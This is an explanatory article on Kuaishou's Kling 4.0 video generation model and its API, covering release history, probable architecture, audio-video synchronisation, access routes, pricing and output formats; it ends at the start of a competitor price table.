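# The Kling 4.0 video generation API: what it does, how to use it and how to judge it

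## What Kuaishou launched and when

Kling 4.0 is a video generation model made by Kling AI, the video subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Kuaishou. It produces new video from text, images, clips or sound. Kling AI released the model to users of its own service on 15 October 2026 and opened an API (application programming interface) for it six days later. The API lets other companies' software send requests to the model and get video back, so a film studio or a design app can generate video with Kling inside its own product.

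Kuaishou is best known for the short-video app of the same name, which an average of 417 million people used each day in the third quarter of 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026), a newspaper article on the company's results. Kuaishou holds a majority of the shares in Kling AI, but Kling has its own offices and an independently run team, as 杨 reported for the financial site Wallstreetcn in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*. Kling has more than 100 million users and more than 50,000 business customers, according to 杨 (2026) in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, an article for the technology site DoNews. The user figure presumably counts everyone who ever signed up, not just people who make video every month.

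### The basic terms

Each request to the model produces one take, a single continuous video that can include changes of shot. Morphic, a video platform that offers the model, lists a take length of 3 to 30 seconds on its product page, *Kling 4.0*.

The simplest request contains only a prompt, a written description of the video the user wants. To specify more, the user can add keyframes and references. A keyframe is an image that fixes how the video looks at a chosen moment. A reference is an image, clip, saved subject or voice sample that the video should resemble without reproducing it at any fixed moment.

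Suppose a kettle manufacturer wants a 20-second advertisement and has one good photograph of the kettle on a stove. If the manufacturer uses the photograph as a keyframe for the first moment, the video should open on that picture, with the same stove, angle and light. With the photograph as a reference, only the kettle needs to be recognisable, and the scene could be a campsite. Adobe, which offers Kling 4.0 in its Firefly service, makes much the same distinction in its instructions, where images and videos "guide your generation", while keyframes give "even more control over the action".

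Kling 4.0 takes up to ten keyframes. It also takes up to 15 references, with at most ten images, five clips and seven subjects. A subject, which Morphic calls an "element", is a saved character or object that the user can reuse in later requests. Ten images and five clips use up all 15 references, leaving no room for a subject or a voice.

References don't have to look like the finished video. 杨's DoNews article lists storyboards, wireframes and drawings of a character from three sides among the accepted images, and untextured 3D animations and depth maps among the accepted clips. In a depth map, the shade of each point shows its distance from the camera. These clips convey movement and layout but no surface detail.

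Native audio is speech, sound effects and music that the model generates together with the video. It matters most when a character talks, because the lips have to match the voice. Kuaishou promises stereo sound and closer lip-sync in 4.0. The supported languages it lists include Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, German, French and Hindi, and the accents and dialects include Cantonese, Sichuanese and Indian English.

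### The preview and the full release

Kling announced the model on the evening of Monday 28 September 2026. 东方财富网's *快手可灵4.0将于10月正式上线* (2026), published at 23:42 that night, gives the same date for the announcement. 杨's report for Wallstreetcn appeared nine minutes later.

Very few people had access that evening. Kling began a closed test of the full model, according to 钛媒体's *可灵AI全新Kling 4.0开启内测，4.0 Flash已开放体验*. It also opened Kling 4.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper version with shorter takes, to holders of its "black gold" annual membership. The testers included professional film-makers such as the Korean director Kim Sung-su, who used the September test for a difficult shot in a short film, *Worm Train*, in which a passenger and a giant insect keep colliding in a packed railway carriage. Kim praised the result, but is not a neutral judge because the director also presents work made with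 Kling at a film market.

The full model reached ordinary users on 15 October. A Shanghai Securities News report, carried by 东方财富网 as *AI影视火爆 可灵Kling 4.0重磅发布* (2026), says the model went live in the morning, while 钛媒体's *可灵4.0正式全量上线* says Kling announced the full release in the evening. Both may be right if Kling released the model first and announced it later.

The "full release" included less than the headlines suggested, which matters to buyers. *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026) reprints Kling's own introduction of 28 September at length. The DoNews article on the October release also reads like company text. Comparing the two shows which features Kling offered on each date and which it only promised.

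| Feature | Introduction of 28 September | Account of the 15 October release |
|---|---|---|
| Takes of up to 30 seconds | Part of the model | Part of the model |
| Up to ten keyframes | Part of the model | Part of the model |
| 10-bit HDR | Coming soon | Part of the model |
| 4K output | Coming soon, together with HDR | Promised |
| 21:9 widescreen | Part of the model | Promised |
| Extending a video to two minutes | Coming soon | Promised for later |
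| Access for AI agents | No mention | Part of the model |
| API | No mention | Coming soon |

HDR stands for high dynamic range. Ten-bit video has 1,024 levels for each colour, compared with 256 in ordinary 8-bit video, so an editor has more room to adjust bright windows and dark corners.

The widescreen row is odd because the feature seems to go backwards. The October sentence that promises 21:9 also describes 1080p as a future feature, though Morphic now sells it, so the future tense may be loose writing rather than a schedule. It would still be unwise to treat 4K as a settled part of the October release. Kling's introduction marked 4K HDR "coming soon", but several news items, including 钛媒体's, list it as a feature of Kling 4.0 without that label.

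Agents could use Kling 4.0 through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, or through a command-line interface, which takes typed commands instead of clicks. Creators could therefore have an agent run reference and keyframe jobs from 15 October, some days before the API existed.

### The API opening and the first-wave platforms

Kling opened the API on the evening of 21 October. 温 (2026) reported the launch in *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* at 23:23 that night, which rules out the date of 22 October given in 财经网's *可灵新模型Kling4.0API上线* (2026). The later date looks like an editing error, because 财经网 credits the STAR Market Daily, whose report gives no launch date in the version carried by 东方财富网, *可灵新模型Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (2026), and was published on the morning of the 22nd.

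Ten third-party services had Kling 4.0 at the opening. 爱范儿's *Kling 4.0 API正式首发* (2026), a notice on a Chinese technology site, names them:

- Nadou Pro, from the streaming company iQiyi
- Higgsfield
- LibTV
- Magnific (Freepik)
- Meitu
- OpenArt
- OiiOii
- TapNow
- Miora, from Tencent
- updream

The list ends with the character 等, which usually means "and others", so there may have been more partners. 东方财富网 and 财经网 print the same ten names in the same order, but this is weak confirmation because all three outlets are almost certainly copying one announcement, and none describes trying the model on any of the ten services. The list is a reliable record of whom Kling counted as launch partners, but it is not evidence that every service was working that night.

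A business that was not on the list may have had to wait. On 21 October Kling spoke of opening the API "gradually" to enterprise customers and developers worldwide. A month later 每日经济新闻 wrote that the API opened to the same groups on 28 October. No other report gives this date, and the article gives no source for it. The named platforms may have gone first and everyone else a week later, as the word "gradually" suggests, or the newspaper may have got the launch date wrong. If access was staged, anyone who published results between those two dates was probably using a platform or Kling's own site, where the available settings may differ from those of a direct API call.

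The model has since spread beyond the first wave. Neither Morphic nor Adobe was among the ten, and both now offer it.

### What earlier versions had added

Kuaishou released the first Kling model in June 2024, and its videos were silent. Version 2.6 was the first to generate speech and sound effects along with the picture.

Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. TechIntelPro's *Kling AI Unveils 3.0 Models with 15s Video and Native Audio* (2026) reported the launch on 5 February. The series had four models, two for video and two for still images. Clips could now last up to 15 seconds, and native audio covered several languages, dialects and accents. Kling AI said the series came from a single training framework that handled text, images, audio and video together, so users could generate and edit a clip in the same workflow.

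On 23 April 2026 Kling added native 4K to the 3.0 series, which means the model generates video directly at 3840 by 2160 pixels. The usual alternative is to generate a smaller picture and enlarge it with a second program, an upscaler, which has to invent the missing detail and can change a face or a costume from one shot to the next. In its May post on the feature, Kling AI (2026) called this the world's first native 4K video model and quoted several satisfied studios. One of them, Wonder Studios, said it wanted native 4K mainly because upscalers alter characters. Kling picked these customers for its own blog, so their quotes show that professionals used the feature but are little evidence of how often it failed.

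The clearest change in 4.0 is that the longest take doubles from 15 seconds to 30. Kling also raised the prompt limit to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is enough for a detailed shooting script. Resolution did not obviously improve. The 3.0 series had offered 4K for almost six months when Kling released 4.0, for which 4K was still only promised, so a team that delivers in 4K should check the exact version and platform before it switches.

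Sample clips on a page about Kling 4.0 may come from an older version. Morphic states on its Kling 4.0 page that it made the clips there with Kling 3.0, before the new model arrived, so they can't be used to judge Kling 4.0.

Kling 4.0 can also be confused with Kling Image 4.0, a separate still-image model. Kling AI's *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026) introduced that model in mid-November, and TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) reported that it has its own API.

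## How such a model turns text and images into video with sound

Kuaishou does not appear to have published Kling 4.0's architecture. Two academic benchmarks from November 2026, *HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026) and *ClayBench* (2026), cite the company's press release for the model, which researchers rarely do when a technical report exists. The size of the network, its training data and exactly how it produces 30 seconds of video at once are therefore unknown.

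The Kling team has described some earlier systems, though. *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (Chen, Ci and colleagues, 2025) explains the model that Kling offered in December 2025 as Kling-O1. It covers pictures but not the generation of sound. For sound, the best guide is Klear, a research model that *Unified Multi-Task Audio-Video Joint Generation* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presented in January 2026. Any account of Kling 4.0's internals is an inference from these older systems. The inference is fairly safe for the broad design, which most current video models share, but much less safe for the details.

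### From a prompt to pixels

Kling-Omni first passes the user's request to a prompt enhancer, a language model that also accepts images and video. The enhancer rewrites the prompt to resemble the descriptions in the training data, because the video generator works best with those. The Kling team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for factual correctness, plausibility, rich content and similarity to the training prompts. 杨's October article describes Kling 4.0 as expanding prompts in much the same way, so Kling 4.0 probably still has this stage. It may add details the user didn't ask for, such as furniture in a room that was meant to be bare.

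The generator works on a compressed form of the video, called a latent, because video has too many pixels to process directly. One second of 1280 by 720 video at 24 frames per second contains about 22 million. An encoder turns the pixels into a latent, which is a much smaller grid where each position holds a list of numbers summarising a small patch of the picture over a short time. A decoder turns the latent back into pixels. Developers train the encoder and decoder together so that the decoded video looks as much like the original as possible.

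Klear's grid has three time steps per second and is 16 times smaller than the picture in height and width. A 720p video has 80 × 45 = 3,600 positions per time step, or 10,800 per second, and each position covers about 2,000 pixels. Each position becomes a token, the unit the network processes. The prompt is also turned into tokens, and Kling-Omni places text and visual tokens in a shared numerical space so that the network can compare a word directly with a patch of video.

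When a user requests a new video, the encoder has nothing to compress except the keyframes and references. The generator starts from a grid of random numbers with the shape of the finished latent. A diffusion transformer then removes the noise over several steps, and at each step it relates every part of the video to every other part by an operation called attention:

$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

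The network calculates three lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect these lists for all tokens. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for each query against each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of all the values. This is how the tokens for a hand in second 12 can receive information about the glove from second 3 that it should be wearing. Klear repeats the operation in 32 layers.

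After removing the noise, Kling-Omni passes its low-resolution latent to a super-resolution module, a second diffusion model that began as a copy of the generator. The module also has access to the prompt and the user's references, so it can take details such as the weave of a jacket from a reference photograph, which an ordinary upscaler would have to infer. Finally, the decoder turns the result into pixels.

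### How the network learns to remove noise

The Kling-Omni report gives no formula for the basic training objective, but Wang and colleagues give one for Klear. The team's 2025 sound model used the same method, flow matching, so Kling 4.0 may well use it too. The objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\quad\text{where}\quad x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$$

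- $x_1$ is the latent of a real example from the training data.
- $x_0$ is random noise of the same size, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It sets the mixture $x_t$ that the network receives, which is pure noise at $t=0$ and the clean latent at $t=1$.
- $c$ is the condition, such as the encoded prompt.
- $v_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, of which Klear has 26 billion.
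- $x_1-x_0$ is the correct answer, the "velocity" that leads in a straight line from the noise to the real latent.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many random draws.

If one number in the latent has a real value of 1.0 and the noise is −0.4, the correct velocity is 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4. At $t=0.25$ the network receives 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.05. If it predicts a velocity of 1.2, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

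To generate a result, the model starts from noise, predicts the velocity, moves a short way in that direction and predicts again. *Kling-Foley* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the team's sound model, reports using 20 steps of 0.05 each. One big step would usually give a blur, because the starting noise doesn't indicate which of many possible results is coming, so the best prediction is roughly an average of them all. Later steps have more information because the result is already partly formed.

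The starting noise is also why the same request can produce a good video one time and a bad one the next. The Kling team used this variation to train Kling-Omni. It generated several videos from the same inputs with different noise, had people pick the better and worse ones, and trained the model towards their choices with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs. The evaluation focused on movement and whether the picture stayed coherent.

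### Why a longer take costs so much more

Doubling the longest take from 15 seconds to 30 doubles the number of video tokens. Full attention compares every token with every other, so the number of pairs quadruples. The figures below assume Klear's compression and one token per latent position.

| Take | Video tokens | Pairs in full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds at 720p | 162,000 | 26 billion |
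| 30 seconds at 720p | 324,000 | 105 billion |
| 30 seconds at 1080p | about 730,000 | about 530 billion |
| 30 seconds at 4K | 2.9 million | 8.5 trillion |

Many transformers merge neighbouring positions into one token, which would reduce the numbers in every row but not change the ratios between them. Doubling the length quadruples the computation for attention, but only doubles it for the layers in between, which process each token separately. With the same design, a 30-second take should therefore need between two and four times as much computation as a 15-second one.

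Resolution is an even bigger problem, because going from 720p to 4K multiplies the pairs by 81. Probably no company runs full attention on a 30-second 4K video, so Kling's "native 4K" may include a super-resolution stage inside the model.

Other developers face the same constraints. *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) lists takes of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p for its model, a close competitor of Kling. Wan 3.0, another model that generates sound and picture together, has the same 30-second limit as Kling, according to *OmniVChat* (2026), a paper on generated dialogue.

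One common remedy is to generate a small video first and add detail afterwards, as Kling-Omni does. *DreamX-Creator*, an open system, also pairs a 7-billion-parameter generator with a refiner that works at 2K. But the enlarging stage has far more tokens than the generator, so full attention would take too much computation. Kling-Omni's super-resolution module therefore divides the video into windows and compares tokens only within each window. Doubling the video's length doubles the number of windows, so it only doubles the computation. If the windows were fixed, information could never pass between them, so every odd-numbered layer shifts them by half their size.

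References make the problem worse because they add tokens. On Klear's grid, a 720p reference image would add 3,600 tokens, the same number as a third of a second of video, and a five-second reference clip would add 54,000. In Kling-Omni's super-resolution module, reference tokens attend only to one another, not to the noisy video. Their keys and values therefore don't change between denoising steps, so the module can calculate them once and store them. The Kling-Omni team reports that its caching scheme roughly doubled the speed.

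Taking fewer steps saved the most computation. Kling-Omni originally ran its network 150 times for each video. The team cut this to ten by distillation, which trains a "student" network to do in a few large steps what the original does in many small ones. The student first learned to match the original's path at set points. The team then trained it to produce videos that, as a group, had the same statistical properties as the original's, while continuing the path-matching to keep it from drifting from that path. *TurboT2VA* (2026) applies a related form of distillation to joint video and sound.

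Fewer steps reduce the computation for every take, but it still grows with the square of the video's length. Sparse attention slows that growth by skipping pairs that contribute little. Linear attention replaces the pairwise comparison with a summary whose size doesn't depend on the video's length. *TurboT2VA* cites work that combines the two. It is unknown whether Kling 4.0 uses either. Both carry a risk, particularly for long takes, because the skipped or summarised pairs may include the one that connects a character's two appearances.

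A developer can also make a long video in pieces. *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which covers Kling's work on talking characters, cites cascades, which build a long video in stages, and autoregressive models, which generate each part from what came before. The promised extension of Kling 4.0 videos to two minutes presumably works in pieces too, since two minutes is well over the limit for a single take.

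### Why faces and movements drift

Drift is a gradual change in something that should stay the same, such as a character's face or walk. Making a video in pieces makes drift more likely. If a nose comes out slightly too wide in one piece, that nose is part of the input for the next, and after several pieces the character may no longer look like the same person.

A single long take has an advantage here because full attention connects the last second directly to the first. But the network still has to learn to give enough weight to a face from 20 seconds earlier, which requires long training videos in which people leave the frame and return. The team's published filters don't select for such videos. For Klear, Wang and colleagues split their videos so that each sample had only one scene, and the Kling-Omni filters removed abrupt scene changes and incoherent transitions. Kling-Omni can still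 turn a storyboard into a sequence of several shots, so these filters didn't remove all cuts, and the team may have changed its data for 4.0.

Small faces also lose detail in compression. With Klear's compression, a face 64 pixels wide spans only four latent positions, which leaves little room for what distinguishes one person from another. Later stages have to generate the missing detail, and a super-resolution module that compares tokens only within windows might generate it slightly differently in second 3 and second 25. The module's access to the references should help, so it is worth supplying a clear picture of anyone who appears at a distance.

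Fast movement is difficult for a similar reason. At three time steps per second, a blink or a punch can begin and end within one step, so a single list of numbers has to describe the whole movement.

A model can also keep a face consistent by hardly moving it. Wang and colleagues list this trade-off between faithful appearance and realistic motion among the open problems of generating video from images. The Kling-Omni evaluators scored identity and movement separately. A high identity score means little without the movement score, which included whether there was enough movement.

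### What a keyframe fixes and what a reference guides

A keyframe differs from a reference image in that its tokens have a place on the video's timeline. The two may look the same to the user, and the encoder may even compress them in the same way.

Suppose the kettle manufacturer from the earlier example wants its photograph to appear at second 10. The system can encode the photograph and attach the result to the noisy latent at that point in the video. The network then removes the noise everywhere else. Because movement in its training videos is continuous, it generates neighbouring moments that lead smoothly into and out of the photograph. The photograph's effect is strong around second 10 but weakens further away, so by second 25 the kettle could have a different handle.

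A reference image's tokens enter the attention operation alongside the video's, without being tied to any point in the video, so every moment of the take can draw on them equally. This keeps the handle right at second 25, but it doesn't force any frame to reproduce the photograph.

This account of Kling 4.0 is inference, but both parts of it have a published basis. According to Wang and colleagues, early image-to-video systems either joined the given frame's latent to the noisy video or fed in features from CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text. Joining the latents preserves the picture's layout, while CLIP features mostly convey its content. Kling-Omni accepts a first frame, or a first and a last one. Kling 4.0's ten keyframes could extend the same method, since a system can attach a frame at any time step. Ten keyframes spread evenly from the first moment to the last leave gaps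 of just over three seconds, and the model has to generate the movement in each gap.

For saved subjects, Kling-Omni accepts several images of the same person or object from different angles, with different expressions or in different light. One frontal photograph doesn't show the back of a head, so the model has to generate it without a reference, and the result may differ in each take.

A model also has to learn which aspect of a reference to use, such as a clip's character, camera movement or pacing. Real videos don't come with references attached, so the Kling team used its own image-editing and video-understanding models to create artificial training examples. In one method, it took natural videos and apparently worked backwards to inputs that could have produced them. The same method would suit the depth maps that Kling 4.0 accepts, because software can estimate a depth map from almost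 any video, and the model can then be trained to reconstruct the video from it.

Chen, Ci and colleagues tested these abilities on more than 500 cases involving people, cartoon characters, animals, clothes and props. Experts and professional annotators compared pairs of videos without knowing which model had made which, and judged whether one was better or the two were equal. The team reports that Kling-Omni came out ahead on every criterion, against Google's Veo 3.1 for image references and Runway's Aleph for editing. The blind comparison is a strength, but the team designed the cases, which concentrate on combining references, the task Kling-Omni was built for. The team also says the prompt enhancer significantly improves results but gives no figure. The results are decent evidence that the design works but weak evidence of how it ranks against other models, and the tests didn't cover 30-second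 takes or ten keyframes.

### How sound and picture stay together

The Kling team first added sound to video after the video was finished. Kling-Foley takes a silent video and an optional text description and generates a soundtrack. One network extracts information about what is in the picture, and another, Synchformer, extracts information about when things happen. A diffusion transformer combines this information with the text to produce an audio latent. A decoder turns the latent into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is over time, and further modules convert that into stereo and then into a sound wave.

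Timing is the hard part, partly because sound and picture are represented at different rates. Klear uses three video steps and about 43 audio tokens per second. If a kettle's lid starts to rattle at second 10, that moment is video step 30 but roughly audio token 430. A network that matched video step 30 to audio token 30 would put the sound in the first second. To avoid this, Kling-Foley rescales the time positions of the video to match those of the audio. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that neither this nor putting sound, picture and text into one attention operation guaranteed reliable timing, so they added a separate synchronisation module that supplies timing information matched to each frame.

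A system of this kind can't change the picture, however well it times the sound. If a character's mouth closes in the silent video, an "ah" at that moment won't match it. Joint generation removes this limit because the model generates the speech and the mouth movements together, with each influencing the other at every step.

Klear does this with a single network, or "tower", which puts video, audio and a text description of each into the same attention operation. Sound adds little computation, because thirty seconds of it adds only about 1,300 tokens to the 324,000 for a 720p picture. Wang, Qiang and colleagues write that sound and picture share their time positions, but they also start numbering the audio one after the last video position, which is hard to reconcile with sharing.

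The team trained Klear on several tasks by blocking parts of the attention operation. It learns to make silent video when the audio is blocked and sound when the video is blocked, so it can use training material that has only one of the two. The training set contained 81 million samples after filters kept 27% of the original material. Such a large set may not be necessary. *UniAVGen* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports better overall synchronisation and more consistent voices with 1.3 million training samples than a rival achieved with 30.1 million.

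Wang, Qiang and colleagues compared Klear with systems that make sound and picture one after the other, and with other models that make both together. Two of their measures concern timing. Synchformer estimates how far apart in time the sound and picture are, and SyncNet rates how well lips match speech.

| System | Order of generation | Timing gap (lower is better) | Lip-sync confidence (higher is better) |
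|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM + TemoTkn | Sound, then picture | 1.15 | 2.68 |
| OpenSora + FoleyGen | Picture, then sound | 0.92 | 2.76 |
| OpenSora + See&Hear | Picture, then sound | 0.86 | 2.85 |
| JavisDiT | Together | 0.92 | 3.94 |
| UniVerse-1 | Together | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| Ovi | Together | 0.82 | 4.28 |
| Klear | Together | 0.65 | 6.79 |

The joint models all do better on lip sync, as the argument about closed mouths would predict. On general timing, though, JavisDiT and UniVerse-1 are no better than the systems that add sound to a finished video, so joint generation evidently has to be done well to improve timing. The comparison leaves out Kling-Foley, the team's own system for adding sound, so it doesn't show how much joint generation improves on the best of the older systems.

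Researchers disagree about whether one tower is better than two. A two-tower model has separate but connected networks for sound and picture, and *OmniVChat* describes Seedance 1.5 pro as a design with two branches. In the Klear team's experiment, the single-tower model got 2.8% of spoken words wrong and the two-tower model 67.5%. The size of that gap is suspect because the sound tower started from random weights and had barely learned to speak. The team also tried a pretrained sound tower and reports that it learned faster but still ended up worse, without giving its scores. The experiment doesn't settle which design is better, but the team evidently preferred one tower, which is a reason to think that Kling's later models use one.

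Kling's released models have had capable rivals on sound. When ByteDance had reviewers rate how well sound matched picture from 1 to 5, Kling 2.6 averaged 2.67, Kling 3.0 averaged 2.78 and ByteDance's own Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75. ByteDance designed the test, so Seedance's lead deserves some suspicion, but the company admits that Seedance 2.0 still makes lip-sync errors when several people speak. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), the report on another joint model, contains better results for Kling. Most of its comparisons with Kling 2.6 on synchronisation and speech quality ended in ties, and Kling won more of the rest, while Kandinsky was better at producing the sounds requested in the prompt. Neither test includes Kling 4.0.

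Adding sound afterwards is still useful because an editor can try different soundtracks without changing an approved picture, whereas regenerating picture and sound together may change the actor's performance along with the line. Added sound may be safer for a wordless shot, such as a kettle coming to the boil, but native audio has a clear technical advantage when a character talks to the camera.

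## Choosing a way in, a version and a budget

A team can use Kling 4.0 by connecting its own software to Kling's API, working on a third-party platform, subscribing to Kling's site, or having an AI agent operate the model through MCP or the command line. The underlying model should be the same in each case, but the formats, settings and prices differ.

### Four ways to reach the model

| Route | Who can use it | What it offers | Main advantage |
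|---|---|---|---|
| Kling's API | Businesses and developers, admitted gradually from 21 October | Requests sent straight from the customer's software | Large volumes with little manual work |
| Third-party platform | Anyone with a suitable plan | The settings that the platform has built in | Several companies' models in one place |
| Kling subscription | Individual creators and small teams | Kling's own site | Early access to new models |
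| MCP or command line | Creators who work with AI agents | References and keyframes | Automation without building an integration |

The API suits a company that generates video inside its own product or needs hundreds of clips with the same settings. Customers can buy units in advance. According to *All Kling API Plans & Pricing*, by the price tracker CostBench, the smallest standard package contains 5,000 units and allows 20 requests to run at once. The units expire after 180 days, so a customer has to use about 830 a month to use them all. CostBench lists the package at both $700 and $500. The higher figure is more likely because it matches the list price of $0.14 per unit.

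The trial packages suit anyone who only wants to test the API. They last 30 days and allow five tasks at once, according to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to video models. Atlas Cloud also warns that API units and subscription credits are separate, so a studio can't spend credits from Kling's website through the API.

The paid API has its own contract, which applies whether the customer buys from Kling AI (可灵 AI) or from a partner platform. Kling can revise the terms and treats continued use as consent. Any promises about reliability would be in the service-level agreement, which the contract incorporates.

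Customers can use Kling 4.0 through a third-party platform that has already integrated it. Ten platforms had the model when the API opened, according to 财经网, and others have joined since. Morphic, for example, offers takes of 3 to 30 seconds at 720p or 1080p, always with sound. Users can start from text, an image, a first and last frame, references or a video to edit, and compare the result with takes from Kling 3.0, Seedance, Veo and MiniMax. Plans range from $19 to $170 a month with annual billing, and the $24 plan has the cheapest credits, at about 0.66 cents each. Morphic advertises 10% off Kling 4.0 generations but doesn't list their price in credits next to the plans, so it's worth running a short take first to see what it costs.

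Adobe Firefly is the more obvious choice for people who already edit in Adobe's programs. Adobe says users can open Kling 4.0 from the Quick Actions menu, add references or keyframes, and then download the result as an MP4 or continue in an Adobe app. However, according to Adobe's November instructions, Firefly's timeline editor, which is in beta, has Kling 2.5 Turbo, 3.0 and 3.0 Omni but not 4.0.

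Companies may not be able to use Kling through Firefly. In June, Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* restricted Chinese models such as Kling to individual subscribers, which excluded team and enterprise plans. Adobe has since published general guidance on how enterprise administrators control partner models, which states that the customer's existing Adobe agreement covers their use. It isn't clear whether Adobe has lifted the restriction on Kling, so a company should ask before planning a project around Firefly. Adobe also sends the user's prompts and reference files to the model's developer, although the contract forbids the developer to train on them.

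A Kling subscription is the quickest way to try the model without writing code. Atlas Cloud's pricing guide, *The Full Kling AI Pricing Breakdown and Free vs Paid Comparison*, put the range at $0 to roughly $180 a month when Kling 3.0 was current. The fee buys credits, so heavy users pay more. In *Kling Passes Compute Costs to Users*, the research firm Sacra found that going from silent 720p to 1080p with sound doubled the credits used per second.

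Serious testing can use up a lot of credits. The Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, reports spending tens of thousands of credits on Kling 4.0 in one evening. CostBench quotes a complaint from a customer who had paid about $95 for 8,000 credits, and at that rate 20,000 would cost almost $240. Other complaints on the page concern unwanted renewals and credits that expired unused. They come largely from Trustpilot, where Kling scored 1.1 out of 5 from only 24 reviews. People with a grievance are more likely to post there, so the score doesn't reliably show how often such problems occur, but the renewal date is still worth checking.

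The agent connections suit someone who wants automation but isn't building a product. The command line also works without an agent, for example in a script that makes a video from each photograph in a folder. An agent that keeps retrying a bad prompt can spend a lot of money, so it needs a fixed limit on the number of takes.

The manufacturer from the earlier example should probably use a subscription or Firefly for a single kettle advertisement. The API would start to make sense if the manufacturer wanted a separate video for every product in its catalogue.

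### Kling 4.0 or Flash

| | Kling 4.0 | Kling 4.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Length of take | 3 to 30 seconds | 3 to 20 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p and 1080p, with 4K listed for the model | 720p |
| Dynamic range | Standard, with HDR announced | Standard |
| Text, image and reference input | Yes | Yes |
| Keyframes, first and last frame | Yes | Not listed |
| Best use | Finished shots | Drafts and large batches of short clips |

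This comparison follows Morphic's description of the two versions. Flash is good enough for some finished work, such as social media clips watched on a phone, but its main attraction is that it lets you try out ideas cheaply. 数字生命卡兹克 writes that Flash had a very good reputation among early users for price, speed and quality, and recommends using it to settle on an idea before paying for the larger model.

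A good Flash draft doesn't guarantee a good final take, because the full model will generate the scene again from new noise, and the actor's gestures and the camera's path will change. The draft mainly tests whether the prompt produces the right action and the references produce a recognisable product. It can't test the last third of a 30-second take or a plan that depends on ten keyframes.

### Which output formats work now

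Much of the confusion about 4K comes from the September introduction that 杨 reprinted, which labels 4K HDR "coming soon". This could mean that 4K itself was not ready, or that only the HDR version was missing. Morphic evidently reads it the second way, since it lists 4K among the model's resolutions and marks only HDR as coming soon.

The conflicting October reports don't settle the matter. *可灵AI上线Kling 4.0* (格隆汇, 2026), a short item from a financial news service, lists HDR, 4K and 21:9 all as supported, but none of the reports mentions anyone checking a downloaded file.

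The platforms' own settings are better evidence, because customers would soon notice if an advertised resolution didn't work.

| Format | Kling's own site or API | Morphic | Adobe Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1080p | Yes, since both platforms sell it | Yes | Yes |
| 4K | Listed for the model, but reports conflict | No | No rate listed |
| 10-bit HDR | Reports conflict | Coming soon | Not listed |
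| 21:9 | Listed for the model | Listed, with an example prompt | Not confirmed |

A buyer can therefore rely on 1080p in standard dynamic range. 4K and HDR may work on Kling's own site or through its API, but buyers should make a test file before promising them to a client. The widescreen format is more likely to work, since Kling's introduction included it without a "coming soon" label. If a platform lacks it, an editor can crop a 1080p picture to 1920 by 823 pixels. This removes 24% of the height, so the user should ask in the prompt for empty space at the top and bottom.

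The free program ffprobe shows what a downloaded file contains. A standard widescreen 4K file should measure 3840 by 2160 pixels. An HDR file should have ten bits per colour and a transfer function (the rule that converts stored numbers into brightness) labelled PQ or HLG. A ten-bit file without either label is probably ordinary video with finer steps between shades. ffprobe can't show whether the model generated the 4K detail or an upscaler added it.

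A team that must deliver native 4K now could use Kling 3.0 instead. Its 4K price is known, but each take can last at most 15 seconds.

### What the API costs

Kling does not appear to have published an API price for version 4.0. It had not done so by mid-October, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an article on the price war among Chinese video models. CostBench's list, partly rechecked on 12 November, still covers only version 3.0 and earlier. Business customers may well have seen an unpublished price.

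The official rates for Kling 3.0, in dollars per second of video, give a rough idea of what to expect. CostBench last verified them as a set in August 2026.

| Kling 3.0 request | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sound | $0.084 | $0.112 | $0.42 |
| With native audio | $0.112 | $0.14 | $0.42 |
| With a video as input, no sound | $0.126 | $0.168 | $0.42 |

Packages of 30,000 units or more reduce these rates by 10%.

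You can estimate Kling's own rate for 4.0 from Adobe's prices. Adobe charges 20 to 40 credits per second for the Kling 3.0 models, depending on the settings. In each case, that is 223 to 250 credits for every dollar Kling charges for the same request, so Adobe seems to follow Kling's prices fairly closely. For Kling 4.0 with sound, Adobe charges 35 credits per second at 720p and 50 at 1080p. If the relationship still holds, Kling's own price would be about $0.14 to $0.16 per second at 720p and $0.20 to $0.22 at 1080p. A 30-second take at 1080p would cost $6 to $7.

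That is an estimate, and it would be wrong if Adobe had negotiated a special rate or was selling the new model at a loss to attract users. It suggests that 4.0 costs roughly 40% more per second than 3.0, so a customer who doesn't need long takes or several keyframes may be better off with the older version.

### How the competitors compare

Firefly sells several companies' models for the same credits, so you can compare their prices directly. These are Adobe's rates from 10 November, in credits per second of video with sound.

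| Model | Longest take | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
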